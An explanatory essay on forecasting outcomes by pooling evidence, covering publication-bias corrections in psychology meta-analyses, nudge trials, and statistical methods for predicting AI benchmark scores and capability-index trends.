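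A *selection model* estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published, then gives more weight to under-represented results. Suppose a literature contains 20 significant studies with an average effect of 0.5 and five non-significant ones with an average of 0.1, all equally precise. The simple average is 0.42. If significant results were five times as likely to be published, each non-significant study should count five times, which lowers the average to 0.28.

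In practice the ratio is unknown, so the common three-parameter model estimates it together with the average effect and τ². It does this by comparing the published results with the results that would be expected if the true effects followed a normal distribution. The model also assumes that the chance of publication depends only on whether a result is significant. That assumption fails when journals also prefer large effects or when researchers adjust their analyses until the results are significant.

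### Whether the corrections helped

Kvarven and colleagues tried all three methods and concluded that none fully removed the exaggeration. Bartoš and colleagues repeated the test with 13 methods, including their own, RoBMA-PSMA, on the same 15 pairs. The table gives their results for the main methods. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared difference between the pooled estimate and the replication result, so it counts both overestimates and underestimates. The last column is calculated from their error rates.

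| Method | Pooled average divided by replication average | Mean error (d) | Root-mean-square error (d) | Positive findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.59 | 0.259 | 0.310 | 8 of 15 |
| Trim-and-fill (14 pairs) | 2.32 | 0.206 | 0.259 | 8 of 13 |
| Three-parameter selection model | 2.19 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 7 of 12 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.050 | 0.256 | 4 of 5 |
| RoBMA-PSMA | 1.16 | 0.026 | 0.164 | 2 of 3 |

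Trim-and-fill and the selection model removed only about a fifth to a quarter of the mean error. PET-PEESE removed about four fifths, but it raised the standard deviation of the errors for individual effects from about 0.17 without correction to 0.25, so its root-mean-square error was no better than the selection model's. It also missed four of the eight effects that the replications confirmed.

The uncorrected pools showed poor *skill* against a simple baseline. The error figures and correlation from Lewis and colleagues imply that predicting no effect in every case would have had a root-mean-square error of about 0.29, slightly lower than the uncorrected pools' 0.31. Subtracting 0.26 from every pooled effect would have reduced the error to about 0.17, nearly as low as the best method in the table, but nobody knew the size of that correction before the replications.

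The informal working page *Estimation Pub bias* plots each pair and shows where regression failed. For four of the effects, PEESE alone almost exactly matched the replication result. For the effect from Graham and colleagues' study of moral and political beliefs, larger studies had found bigger effects. PEESE therefore treated large gaps in the plot that looked unfavourable as bias in the opposite direction, and raised an estimate that was already too high. The page suggests making no correction when more precise studies find bigger effects.

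RoBMA-PSMA is designed to avoid relying on any one account of the missing studies. It fits 36 models, which differ in whether they include a real effect, variation between studies, and various kinds of selection or small-study effect. It then averages their estimates, giving more weight to models that predicted the published data better. Its estimates were the closest to the replications, but it rarely supported a firm conclusion. For that, Bartoš and colleagues required the data to be at least ten times as likely with an effect as without one, or the reverse, and 12 of the 15 pairs met neither condition.

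Bartoš and colleagues tested their own method, RoBMA-PSMA, on only 15 pairs. Any method that shrinks effects heavily would look good on pairs where the pooled estimates were much too high. To check for this, they applied the method to 28 sets of results from Many Labs 2, a replication project without publication bias, and found no systematic underestimation. In simulations, RoBMA-PSMA had the lowest mean squared error in three of four settings, but ranked ninth of 13 in the setting designed to resemble psychology. It overcorrected there when researchers had manipulated their analyses heavily to reach significance.

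More recent work also shows how much a correction depends on its setting. Replication Index's blog post *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) reports a simulation in which such manipulation led PET to estimate a true effect of 0.2 as −0.4. It also argues that the simulation assumed an unrealistic mix of sample sizes, so the size of that error may not apply to real psychology.

Correcting for publication bias can also leave an estimate too large. People sometimes judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a 2018 meta-analysis of this ease-of-retrieval effect estimated a d of about 0.4 after correction. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports that neither a large study of a nationally representative sample nor the first preregistered direct replication found the effect.

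### Whether the replications understate effects

Kvarven and colleagues treated the replication results as correct. Lewis and colleagues object that this makes the test of corrections for publication bias circular. If the experiments in the meta-analyses really produced larger effects than the replications did, even a perfect correction would leave a gap between the corrected average and the replication result.

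To find out how much of the gap could be due to bias, they made the most extreme assumption they could, that non-significant studies had almost no chance of publication. The correction under that assumption is to discard every significant result in the expected direction and average the rest, which would give 0.10 in the example with 25 studies. They could do this for 13 of the 15 meta-analyses, and the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17. In eight of the 13, the estimate was still above the replication result.

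This is good evidence that selection on significance does not explain the difference in every pair, but it does not rule out other kinds of bias. A researcher who drops inconvenient participants may inflate an estimate without making it significant, and that estimate stays in the analysis. The worst-case average of 0.17 is also close to the average of about 0.16 for all 15 replications, so the conclusion depends on differences within individual pairs, where the estimates are less certain.

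Real variation between experiments explains part of the gap. Lewis and colleagues estimated how much true effects varied within each meta-analysis, after removing sampling error. In the median meta-analysis, 20% of the true effects were at least as small as the replication result. Such a result would usually fall inside a prediction interval, even when it is far from the average. But if the replications came from the same population as the earlier studies, the median share should have been nearer 50%.

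One possible reason is that the participants changed. An original experiment on prejudice asked non-Muslim students in Britain to imagine talking to a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites used Muslims as the outgroup, although the sites spanned nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. The studies in the meta-analysis had chosen outgroups to suit local conditions.

Other replications make this explanation less likely to account for the whole gap. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in Direct Replications in Psychology and Its Association With Effect Size*, examined 68 meta-analyses of multi-laboratory results and found no significant variation between laboratories in 48 of them (71%). If small changes in population often mattered greatly, the effects should have varied in more of these experiments. However, the laboratories in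 each project shared their materials, so the result is only weak evidence about the benefit of adapting materials to each place.

Replications may also find smaller effects because teams carry out the experiment less effectively. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment on how people learn categories. The original effect was 1.49, and the first replication found 0.17. Two of the team then removed small differences from the original method over four further attempts, the last of which found 0.71. The details clearly mattered, but the effect was still less than half the original. Lewis and colleagues also suggest that teams who receive a ready-made protocol may take less care than researchers who have more at stake. They don't test this directly, and they note that attempts to link experimenters' expertise to replication success have failed.

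The choice of effects to replicate may make psychology as a whole look worse than it is. Replication teams may prefer famous or doubtful findings, and most of the 15 effects concern social behaviour, which may be unusually sensitive to context. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine* (Bartoš, 2024) covers more than 68,000 meta-analyses in four fields and reports that correction reduced the median effect in psychology from 0.37 to 0.26, about 30%. In the 15 pairs, RoBMA-PSMA reduced the average by about 55%. A median and a mean are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that these 15 literatures were more biased than usual. A threefold exaggeration should therefore not be taken as typical of psychology.

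### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for instance through a reminder or a simpler letter, without banning anything or offering large payments. Many governments have set up "nudge units". In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with those tested by two American nudge units in 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. The journal nudges raised the share of people taking the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the units' nudges raised it by 1.4 points.

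The government record has no publication bias, because the two units gave the researchers the results of every trial. In a working paper with the same title, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that 87% of these trials had never appeared in a working paper or journal. The journal sample had 26 trials of 74 nudges. Its median nudge reached 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. A typical journal trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 6.3 points. The journal average of 8.7 points also gives every nudge equal weight, however small its trial.

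The working paper's selection model estimated that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten trials with no significant result. Correcting for this lowered the journal average from 8.6 points (almost the same as the simple average) to 3.2, with a standard error of 1.9. The corrected forecast is compatible with the government result, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.5 to 6.9. A second approach, similar to PET, adjusted for the size of effect each trial could detect. It suggested that nudges in well-powered journal trials raised take-up by only about 1 point, so the large published trials would have given a much better forecast than the full average.

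The two sets of nudges also differed in kind. Academic researchers more often met people in person, while the government units relied more on letters and emails, and the units' staff reported tighter institutional limits on what they could try. In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos wrote that publication bias could explain the whole gap, but that the features of the nudges and trials, without any adjustment for power, explained two thirds of it. These explanations overlap because in-person nudges tend to have small samples. The published version attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low power, and most of the rest to the nudges' characteristics, but the 70% figure depends on how the model divides the overlap.

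A lack of academic expertise in government seems unlikely to explain why nudges have smaller effects at scale. The unit that worked with academic fellows had an average effect of 1.0 point, while the one that designed its trials internally averaged 1.7. *Scaling Nudges The Roles of Baseline Motivation and Substitution Effects* (2025) considers two other possible reasons: how motivated people already are and whether the encouraged action replaces another one.

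DellaVigna and Linos also asked academics and practitioners to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median forecast was 4 points and the mean was 5.8, both well above the actual 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that forecasters relied too heavily on published studies. People who worked on nudges in practice had a median forecast of 1.95 points, closer to the actual effect than the selection model's estimate of 3.2.

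## Known AI models on new or larger tests

The simplest AI forecasts keep the model fixed and change only the test. Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 independent questions correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The standard error of the score is then

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

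where s is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it is 2.8 points. The model's score on 2,000 fresh questions from the same population has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(2.8² + 0.9²), or 3.0. The second score should fall within about 6 points of the first, between 74% and 86%, 95% of the time. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small test. Even if the second test had unlimited questions, the margin would only shrink from 5.8 points to 5.5.

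### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but benchmark questions often come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same maths problems in many languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage give less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

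SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column, calculated from his ratios, gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

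| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |

If both tests in the first example were as clustered as MGSM, the margin of 6 points would widen to about 11. If they were as clustered as DROP, it would widen to about 18, and a score of 80% on the first test would be little help in predicting the score on the second.

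A model's score also varies from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs reduces only this part of the error. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score, but even unlimited answers would remove only two thirds of it.

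The gap between two models is easier to forecast than either score if both answer the same questions, since a hard set of questions lowers both scores. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores on individual questions, using the same questions halves the variance of the gap. (Miller's worked example says it falls by a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

### Predicting a full benchmark from part of it

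Evaluators sometimes run only part of a benchmark because the whole would take too long. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that a full set of tests on local computers would take about 200 days, and cut this to about seven by running only some of the questions. In such cases, the pooled result is the score on the subset, which is used to predict the score on the full benchmark.

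This target is slightly easier to hit than a score on fresh questions, because it includes the questions already asked. If the benchmark has N questions and the subset is a random k of them, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s) / k) × √((N − k) / (N − 1))

For a score of 80% on 200 questions from a 1,000-question benchmark, the standard error is 2.5 points with the finite-population correction and 2.8 without it. The corrected error reaches zero when the subset is the whole benchmark.

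Many methods are designed to beat random sampling by choosing especially informative questions. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on 70 benchmarks and found that random subsets were hard to beat. With 10% of the questions from 44 text benchmarks, random subsets missed the full score by 3.17 points on average, compared with 3.26 for TinyBenchmarks, a well-known selection method. Another method, SparseEval, missed by more than 11 points even with half of the questions.

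Random subsets occasionally have large errors, because all the models tend to get the same questions wrong. A subset that happens to be easy makes every model look too good. Ling and colleagues show that testing more models doesn't average this error away. In the example with 200 of 1,000 questions, if the models' answers have a correlation of 0.5, the shared error has a standard deviation of at least 1.8 points. About one random subset in 20 would then overrate or underrate the whole group by 3.5 points or more.

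The paper's own method, BestRand, is meant to avoid subsets that are unrepresentative by chance. It runs a few cheap models on a pool of questions, draws many random subsets from the pool, and keeps the one on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

| Share of questions used | Text, random | Text, BestRand | Agents, random | Agents, BestRand |
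|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 6.27 | 13.32 | 11.94 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 2.67 | 5.48 | 4.82 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 1.73 | 3.65 | 3.14 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 1.56 |

BestRand has an advantage, but it is small compared with the effect of using more questions. *MINCE* (2026) takes this idea further by choosing questions at random. It uses the past results of seven models to simulate how far subset scores differ from full scores, then picks the subset size beyond which extra questions hardly help. The errors are nearly twice as large on agent benchmarks, which test models on multi-step tasks, as on text benchmarks. This is probably because agent benchmarks usually have fewer tasks, so the same percentage gives a smaller sample.

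Some methods predict a model's scores on tests it has not taken. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) assembled the answers of 65 AI models to 109,564 questions and fitted a statistical model in which each answer depends on a few underlying abilities. The method chooses each question based on earlier answers, and after 16 questions it predicted scores on 112 held-out tasks with a mean error below 7 points. For comparison, if a model's true score on a single task was 70%, 16 random questions from that task would estimate that one score with an average error of about 9 points. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also predicts missing benchmark scores from a model's other scores. It estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different prediction methods disagree.

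These methods learn from the answers of earlier models, so they may become less accurate if different questions are hard for a new model. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that researchers usually calibrate them on distinct models, whereas a company may need to test successive versions of one agent. Ling and colleagues tested their method, BestRand, on later models and unfamiliar model families, and reported errors 21.8% lower on average than competing methods. This does not show that BestRand was as accurate on unfamiliar models as on familiar ones.

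### Questions from a later period

Sampling formulas fail when the new questions come from a different population. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting-recognition contest in which the training samples came from Census workers and the official test samples from high-school students. Systems with error rates below 1% on the workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'.

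Thomas and colleagues examined whether time causes a similar shift. They assembled 12 datasets of dated questions, each with 4,067 to about 2.1 million questions. The tasks include answering questions about the news, classifying patents, matching legal citations and rating the severity of software flaws. The questions date from 1999 to 2025. The team tested 13 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 families, plus versions of the six Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, for a total of 19. The models did not change during the study, so any trend in a model's scores came from the questions.

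For each model and dataset, the researchers tested forecasting rules that used only the scores on questions from earlier periods to predict the score for the next one. They forecast by year for all 12 datasets and by month for the ten with suitable dates, and required at least five years or 12 months of unbroken history before each forecast. The baseline was the historical mean, which pools all earlier periods equally, and the simplest alternative was persistence, which repeats the latest score.

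They also used published scores for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that regularly adds new problems. The scores covered 1,055 problems released between May 2023 and April 2025. The table shows the mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Forecasting rule | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
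| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped Holt (a trend that levels off) | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA (a standard time-series model) | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

On the main datasets, persistence reduced the error by 35.1% for yearly forecasts and 19.8% for monthly ones, but these reductions were small in absolute terms, at about 1.1 and 0.4 points. On LiveCodeBench it reduced the error by 45.1%, or 7 points, which is enough to change a judgement about whether a model is good enough for a job.

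#### Why the pooled score did worse

Suppose a model's score falls by 2 points with each year's questions, from 70% to 62% over five years, and the next score is 60%. The historical mean predicts 66%, which is 6 points too high, while persistence predicts 62%, which is 2 points too high. The patent dataset has 10,000 questions for each year, so a single year's score already has a standard error of at most half a point. Pooling the older years therefore adds very little precision and pulls the forecast towards an outdated level.

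When Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both scored higher on questions about more recent news but lower on citation questions from more recent scientific papers. In both cases, the latest year's score was the best single-year predictor of the next year's. Prediction errors also grew steadily with the age of the evaluation across the 19 open models. On LiveCodeBench, with closely related models counted as one, month-old scores were off by 8.2 points on average and year-old scores by 18.7.

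Persistence would be less accurate than the historical mean if the scores varied only by chance. If each period's score has sampling variance v around a constant level, the expected squared error of persistence is 2v, because both the old and the new score contain noise. The historical mean of n periods has an expected squared error of v(1 + 1/n), or 1.2v with five periods. Persistence can therefore be more accurate only when real change between periods outweighs the extra noise.

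This trade-off probably explains the monthly results. A month has fewer questions than a year, so its score is noisier, and less real change occurs between one month and the next. Exponential smoothing compromises between the two simple rules:

new forecast = a × latest score + (1 − a) × previous forecast

When a is between 0 and 1, recent scores count most, but older ones still help average out the noise. This weighting reduced the monthly error from 1.74 points with persistence to 1.37. Chronos-2, a large neural network trained to forecast many kinds of time series, reduced it slightly more, to 1.34. For yearly forecasts, Chronos-2 beat persistence by 0.06 points, and on LiveCodeBench no method beat persistence. Most of the improvement came from giving old scores less weight, which requires no special software.

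#### How far the result applies

An important limitation of the main backtest is that most of its questions are older than the models. Llama 3.1, for example, came out in 2024, so nobody in 2012 could have used its score on 2012 questions to forecast its score on 2013 questions. The forecasting rule used no data from later periods, but the model may have learned about them in training. A trend in its scores may partly reflect how much of its training text came from each period. Developers, however, usually want to know how a model will handle questions written after its training ended.

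Thomas and colleagues tested that situation more closely on LiveCodeBench by scoring only forecasts for months after each model's training cutoff. Persistence still reduced the error by 49.4%, and by 39.0% when they also excluded all earlier months from the forecasting data. In a separate check, they gave every month 32 problems, and the average reduction was 36.6%. The result therefore doesn't depend on leaked problems or on a handful of months with few problems. However, the benchmark covers only two years and forecasts need a year of history, so all 28 models share about a dozen target months. Their forecasts therefore tend to succeed or fail together.

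#### Choosing between models

Thomas and colleagues tested how well the forecasts worked for choosing a model. They formed every possible shortlist of a given size from the 19 models, picked the model with the highest forecast from each, and compared it with the one that later did best. With yearly data, choosing by either persistence or Chronos-2 found the best model more often than choosing by the historical mean. It also roughly halved the number of choices that scored more than 2 points below the best model.

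The clearest failure of pooling was on a task where models assign scientific papers to subject categories. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest historical mean for all 11 target years, but Qwen3 32B with reasoning performed best in ten of them. Llama had done better on older papers, and those results kept its average higher long after Qwen3 had overtaken it on newer ones.

With monthly data, persistence led to worse choices between models than the historical mean did, even though its forecasts were more accurate. This can happen when scores change for every model at once. If next month's questions are 3 points harder for all of them, a rule that predicts the drop will make much smaller errors but rank the models the same way. Thomas and colleagues subtracted the average error across the 19 models from each forecast error. Persistence's monthly advantage then fell from 19.8% to 3.3%, while that of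 Chronos-2 fell from 38.2% to 23.3%, and only Chronos-2 improved the monthly choices. Because a low average error doesn't guarantee a good choice between models, a developer comparing two of them should score forecasts of the gap between their scores.

### Tests that nobody has run

A new test has no earlier scores to pool. In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) examined whether a language model could predict the result from a written description of the test. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 1,519 papers. For each result, a language model described the task, data, prompt and scoring method, leaving out the dataset's name and all scores. The forecasting model then predicted a score from 0 to 100.

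The team compared the forecasts with several baselines. One always predicted the average score of the test cases, which no real forecaster would know in advance. Another, called nearest neighbours, averaged the scores of the cases with the most similar descriptions. The table gives mean absolute errors in points.

| Forecaster | 2023–2024 (767 cases) | 2025 (1,523 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all test cases | 21.4 | 23.0 |
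| Nearest neighbours | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.6 |

The nearest-neighbour method is the closest of these to an ordinary pooled result, and it was barely better than predicting the overall average every time. Tests that look similar can differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 reduced the baseline error by 31% for the older cases and 37% for the newer ones. The 2025 papers appeared after its training cutoff, so memorised scores are unlikely to explain its success. It was almost as accurate for newly introduced datasets (an error of 15.1 points) as for established ones (14.7 points).

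When the models could search past papers other than those behind each result, GPT-5's error fell slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0 points, but Qwen3's rose from 19.6 to 20.8. GPT-5 made about three searches per case and Qwen3 fewer than one, and most of the papers they found were only moderately relevant. Park and colleagues had first tried GPT-5's built-in web search, but an audit showed that it made roughly 70% of the source papers identifiable.

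To rule out such leakage more firmly, the team made forecasts for 79 results in 52 papers as they appeared in September 2025, before search engines had indexed them. GPT-5 with web search had an error of 14.0 points, compared with 25.5 for the average of the test cases. Without search the error was 15.0, a one-point difference that could easily be due to chance with only 79 cases.

GPT-5 also gave a confidence level with each forecast. On the cases scored by accuracy, its error fell to 9.9 points when the team kept only the forecasts with the highest confidence. In the September test, the 23 forecasts with confidence above 50% had an average error of 9.3. Both figures leave out the forecasts with lower confidence, so they can't be used as the expected error for a randomly chosen new test.

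Seven researchers in language processing and machine learning tried the same task on 20 cases each. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 and 21.7 for predicting the average of those cases every time. They had two or three minutes per case and could not look anything up, so experts with more time might do better.

Park and colleagues propose using these forecasts to plan pilot studies, but say the forecasts are too coarse to separate a model that scores 73% from one that scores 74%. In one example, their system predicted from descriptions alone that GPT-4o would solve 68% of a radio programme's word puzzles for live callers and 14% of its harder weekly challenges. The actual scores were 65% and 6%. A benchmark designer could have used the predictions to see that the weekly challenges leave more room for improvement.

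A very small pilot would predict a model's score about as well as GPT-5 does from a description. If a model would answer half of a test's questions correctly, its score on eight random questions would differ from its full score by about 14 points on average, roughly the same as GPT-5's error. With sixteen questions, the average error would fall to about 9.9 points, the same as for GPT-5's most confident forecasts. Predicting from a description is therefore most useful when even a few realistic questions would be expensive to write or run.

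## New AI models predicted from the scores of earlier ones

Predicting the scores of a model that does not exist yet is harder than predicting a known model's score on a new test. The new model will probably be stronger than its predecessors, so the average of their scores predicts its scores poorly. Forecasters mainly pool results across models either by reducing many benchmarks to one capability score or by fitting a trend to the results of successive models by release date. They can also combine the two methods by extending the trend in the capability score and then converting it back into a benchmark result.

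### A common capability score

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) starts with the scores of 77 open models on eight benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few weighted combinations of the eight scores can hold most of the information. The researchers calculated the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most, then the next most, and so on. The first combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%.

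Their forecasting model has two equations:

S = θ × log(training compute) + ν

ln(E / (1 − E)) = βS + α

S is a model's capability, training compute is the amount of calculation used to train it, and E is its error rate on the benchmark being predicted. (With several components, S and β are lists of numbers.) θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. β and α are the same for every family, so a forecaster can apply a curve fitted to old families to a new one. Ruan and colleagues report that models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks. This was a backtest, since GPT-4 already existed, but they also registered their fitted curves in advance to check against future models.

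Principal component analysis needs an almost complete table, and a table covering many years has large gaps because developers stop running old tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this by fitting one equation to whatever scores exist:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting program chooses all these values together to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The team used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.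 Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its steepness at 1.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.2 and a steepness of 3. GPT-4o, with an estimated capability of 1.77, should score 22%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 79%. The capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, one more year would raise the score to 95%, and a second year only to 99%. Capability would still be rising as fast as before, but the benchmark would be *saturated*, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them.

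The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI updates continuously, applies this method on a different scale. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one unit of the original scale is about 24 index points. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166. Astra scored 170 on a separate version of the index for mathematics. On the version for software engineering, it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a buyer who chose a programming model by the overall index would have picked the weaker of the two.

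### Single benchmarks and aggregates

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate. The probability a model gives to the correct answer tends to rise fairly smoothly with model size. But the score depends on whether that probability is higher than the probability of each wrong answer listed. If the correct option rises from 30% to 40% while one wrong option rises from 25% to 45%, the model goes from right to wrong even though it now gives the correct answer a higher probability. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

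In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published results and found predictable scaling on only 39% of tasks. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely. These results are strong evidence against trusting a smooth curve for any one benchmark without testing it first.

An aggregate should be steadier than a single benchmark because the peculiarities of individual benchmarks partly cancel out. Ho and colleagues tested this by using benchmark results to predict the time horizons METR had measured for the same models. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The aggregate capability score had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, had an R² of 0.75. The median for the 18 benchmarks with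 enough data was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, did worse than guessing the average. A few single benchmarks beat the aggregate, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, and a high R² can easily occur by chance with so few models. The models used for the check were also not necessarily newer than those used for the fit, so the result shows that the aggregate can predict performance on another test, but doesn't show that it can predict the performance of future models.

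Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, came closer to a true forecasting test. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each forecasting method to the earlier groups, and predicted the next group's scores on six benchmarks. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the first principal component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The researchers measured errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or, for methods using compute, no model with less compute) had beaten. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

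| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using the principal component as an intermediate step between date and benchmark reduced the error by about a third. The Elo rating improved forecasts that started from a date but made those that started from compute much worse, so an intermediate measure does not guarantee accuracy. Few frontier models were available for scoring, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy.

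A small error in forecasting a model's index score can cause a large error in predicting its benchmark score. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of that mathematics benchmark, early in 2026, and that Fable 5 scored 88%. The two models score 150.0 and 162.5 on Epoch's index. If an S-curve passes through 10% and 88% at those values, an index error of 2 points near the middle of the curve changes the predicted score by 16 percentage points. Pooling results reduces the error in estimating general ability, but the forecaster still needs to know where scores lie on the benchmark's curve, and a new benchmark has few results from which to estimate this.

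### The index trend against later models

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published an estimate that the capability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 index points a year (11 to 16). To test this rate, the table below compares predictions for later models with their values in Epoch AI's 2026 data. Each prediction starts from GPT-5's index value of 150 and adds growth at that rate up to the later model's release date. The value for Astra is the one from Jaeho Lee.

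| Model | Release | Forecast | Estimated index value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.5 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 164.1 | 166 |

The average error is 1.5 points, compared with 10.8 for a forecast that stayed at 150, which gives a skill of 0.86. The first four forecasts lie inside Epoch's 90% intervals for the models' values, and all five are slightly low. They are not five independent successes, because a slowdown in progress in early 2026 would probably have made all the later forecasts too high. The models are in the table because they set records, so the test is of how well the record can be predicted, not the score of whichever model a company releases next.

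The same method is much less accurate when the rate of progress changes. Ho and colleagues found that growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and used the slower rate would have predicted 2.21 for August 2025, roughly the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 reached 2.65 that month. The error is about ten index points, five times the error for Astra over a similar period. The team's own backtest, which fitted a line to the data up to September 2024, was only slightly too low. They chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived immediately afterwards.

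Both backtests use capability estimates from 2025, which draw on results nobody had in 2024. Epoch AI's values also change between editions. Gemini 3 Pro's value is 154.0 in the earlier table and 153.1 in the later one, a difference of more than half the average forecast error above.

Another acceleration may already have begun out of public view. METR investigated Anthropic's internal research in 2026 and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate used Anthropic's own version of the index and included unreleased models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones) that someone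 looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

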